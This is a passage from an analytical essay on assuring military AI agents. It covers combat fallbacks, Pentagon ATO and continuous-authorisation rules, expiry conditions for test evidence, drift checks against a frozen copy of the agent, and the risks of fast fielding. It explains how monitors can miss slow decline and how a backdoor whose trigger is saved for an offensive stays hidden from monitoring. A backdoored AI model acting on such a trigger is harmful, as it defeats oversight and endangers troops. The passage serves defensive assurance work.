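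In combat, there is often no safe fallback. Stopping a convoy on an open road under artillery fire can be worse than continuing to the wrong village. A battalion that is about to run out of ammunition needs the trucks even if their route is doubtful. Switching off a ship's automatic missile defence may let a missile through, but leaving it on may endanger a friendly aircraft. Even an agent that only proposes plans has this problem if the staff can no longer plan without it.

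When stopping can also kill people, the brigade needs evidence of how often the monitor makes the wrong decision, as well as evidence about the agent. Commanders can reduce the problem by choosing in advance a fallback for each phase of an operation, such as "return" until the river crossing and "continue to the far bank" after it. They can also keep a small staff that plans by hand. If neither is possible, a monitor adds much less to the assurance case than it does on an F-16, and the brigade needs correspondingly better evidence about the agent itself.

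### How the Pentagon approves software

US military systems need an authorisation to operate (ATO), a formal decision by a senior official to accept the cybersecurity risk of using a system for a particular purpose. The process follows the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) describes the steps. A programme first classifies its system by the sensitivity of the information it handles. It then selects security controls, usually several hundred, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Contractors put these in place and submit evidence, an assessor reviews it, and the authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approval lasts up to three years.

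Approval can be slow, though nobody has consistent figures. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects, in which approvals took as long as 36 months. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. Few assessors understand the software, the threats, the mission and the paperwork, so the process often produces completed checklists without much insight into the risk. Officials also have an incentive to delay, because the law emphasises preventing breaches and no mechanism holds them accountable for late delivery.

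The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the framework to AI. The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an ATO, but the model itself does not. A team assesses the model's security and adds the results to the file for the whole system. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new ATO, but the team must check that the model does not create an unacceptable risk, and the authorising official makes the final decision. Security teams must review the controls at least once a year.

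This is practical, because a full approval for every new model could take longer than the model's useful life. But it suits conventional software components better than agents. Replacing the planning agent's model may change which road the agent prefers while leaving the server's security unchanged. The guide does not set performance standards. Authorising officials should consider a model's performance figures when making decisions, but they are not responsible for its performance. The department relies on separate test policies to catch bad advice.

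Other rules are still developing. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted programming treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes to functions critical for security or safety. The instruction also makes the guide's security requirements mandatory for AI tools used to write proprietary software. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026) reports that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it.

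### Evidence that expires

An ATO ends on a set date. *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2018), from DCSA, the defence agency that oversees contractors' security, tells contractors that they must stop processing on a system once its ATO expires. But evidence about an agent becomes outdated when the software changes, not on a set date. The proof of an unchanged dispatch program could remain valid for ten years, while a supplier can make 300 trials of the planning agent obsolete overnight by replacing the model.

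The department has been trying to replace periodic approval for years. In a memo on continuous authorisation, the Department of Defense (2022) admitted that it had concentrated on obtaining authorisations to operate (ATOs) and had fallen short on monitoring risk afterwards. Under continuous authorisation, a system keeps its approval as long as its owners can show they are managing the risk. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains that such an ATO needs no end date if monitoring keeps supplying the necessary security information. The authorising official remains accountable for the risk.

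In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a broader replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system enters service, and dashboards are supposed to show threats as they appear. The aim is to end "snapshot in time" assessments. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in 2026 that the overhaul was still in progress. The AI guide of July 2025 also left the criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems for later.

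Security monitoring alone would not show that an agent's plans are getting worse. Richard and colleagues want each piece of evidence to have an expiry condition and an owner. The brigade might use the following conditions and owners.

| Evidence | It expires when | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the dispatch agent's checks | Anyone changes the program or its rules | Software supplier |
| 300 clean trials of the planning agent | The model, tools or instructions change, or 30 days pass | Brigade test team |
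| A red team's failure to break in | The system changes or a new kind of attack appears | Outside test team |
| The officer's catch rate on planted errors | Another officer takes over or the workload doubles | Officer's commander |

Changes in the agent's notes are harder to put in such a table because they happen every day. One method in the study is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and give it a sample of the live problems. If the working agent and the copy disagree more than two runs of the copy normally do, the notes have probably changed the working agent's behaviour. The copy stays fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline.

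The owner also needs the authority to suspend the agent when evidence expires, or the brigade may simply carry on using it.

### Fielding fast

Delay can also kill people. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software faults while fixes waited for an ATO. The account is anonymous and gives no checkable details, but the mechanism is plausible, because an old version that has passed every test can be more dangerous than a new one that has passed only a few. A programme with a fix ready may have to choose between installing it without clear authority and leaving operators with a known fault.

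Some evidence is also available only after deployment, as Richard and colleagues accept. No test range reproduces a real brigade's reports, habits and mistakes. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. Running 300 trials at 20 a night would take half that time, so supporters of fast fielding reasonably want to learn from operations instead of trying to settle everything first.

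Carroll would require a system to meet the most critical security controls, then replace the rest of the checklist with automated AI red teams that attack it throughout its life. This addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests, because the red teams choose their inputs and always attack the current version. She acknowledges that this approach would create a valuable collection of known weaknesses, and that staff might trust the AI's findings too much. A red team that looks for break-ins would also do little to reveal that a system had chosen a poor road.

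The first argument against fast fielding is that monitoring usually detects a failure after it has happened. Suppose a new model raises the planning agent's rate of serious mistakes from 1% to 3%. At 20 plans a night, the brigade will see about four mistakes in the first week instead of one or two. An alarm set at five mistakes a week would go off by chance in only about 1.4% of normal weeks, but it would have a 59% chance of missing the deterioration in that first week. These figures assume that the brigade recognises every mistake at once, but a bad route can go unnoticed if the enemy happened not to be watching it.

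An enemy can also save a backdoor's trigger phrase for an offensive. If the backdoor responds only to that phrase, a year of good monitoring results will contain no trace of it.

The monitoring also may not happen. Carroll reports that continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014 and is still rarely achieved. In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered its independent operational test office to cut its staff by about half. If the people and tools for monitoring do not arrive, systems will be fielded quickly without continuous monitoring.

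The case for speed is therefore strong where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse, as with fuel forecasts, and weak for decisions about convoys and targets. In MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*, Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, describes a gradual approach to network defence. People would first approve each response rule that the AI proposes, then let some rules take effect automatically as they gain confidence. He wants AI to make some defensive decisions in real time, but says the department does not yet know how to accredit those decisions or be sure that an adversary has not hijacked them.

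The brigade could start one stage earlier by running the planning agent alongside the staff for a few weeks without acting on its plans. This would supply several hundred realistic trials at no risk to the drivers and show how often the agent disagrees with experienced planners. It would reveal much less about deliberate attacks, because an enemy has little reason to use up an effective attack while the brigade isn't following the agent's plans.
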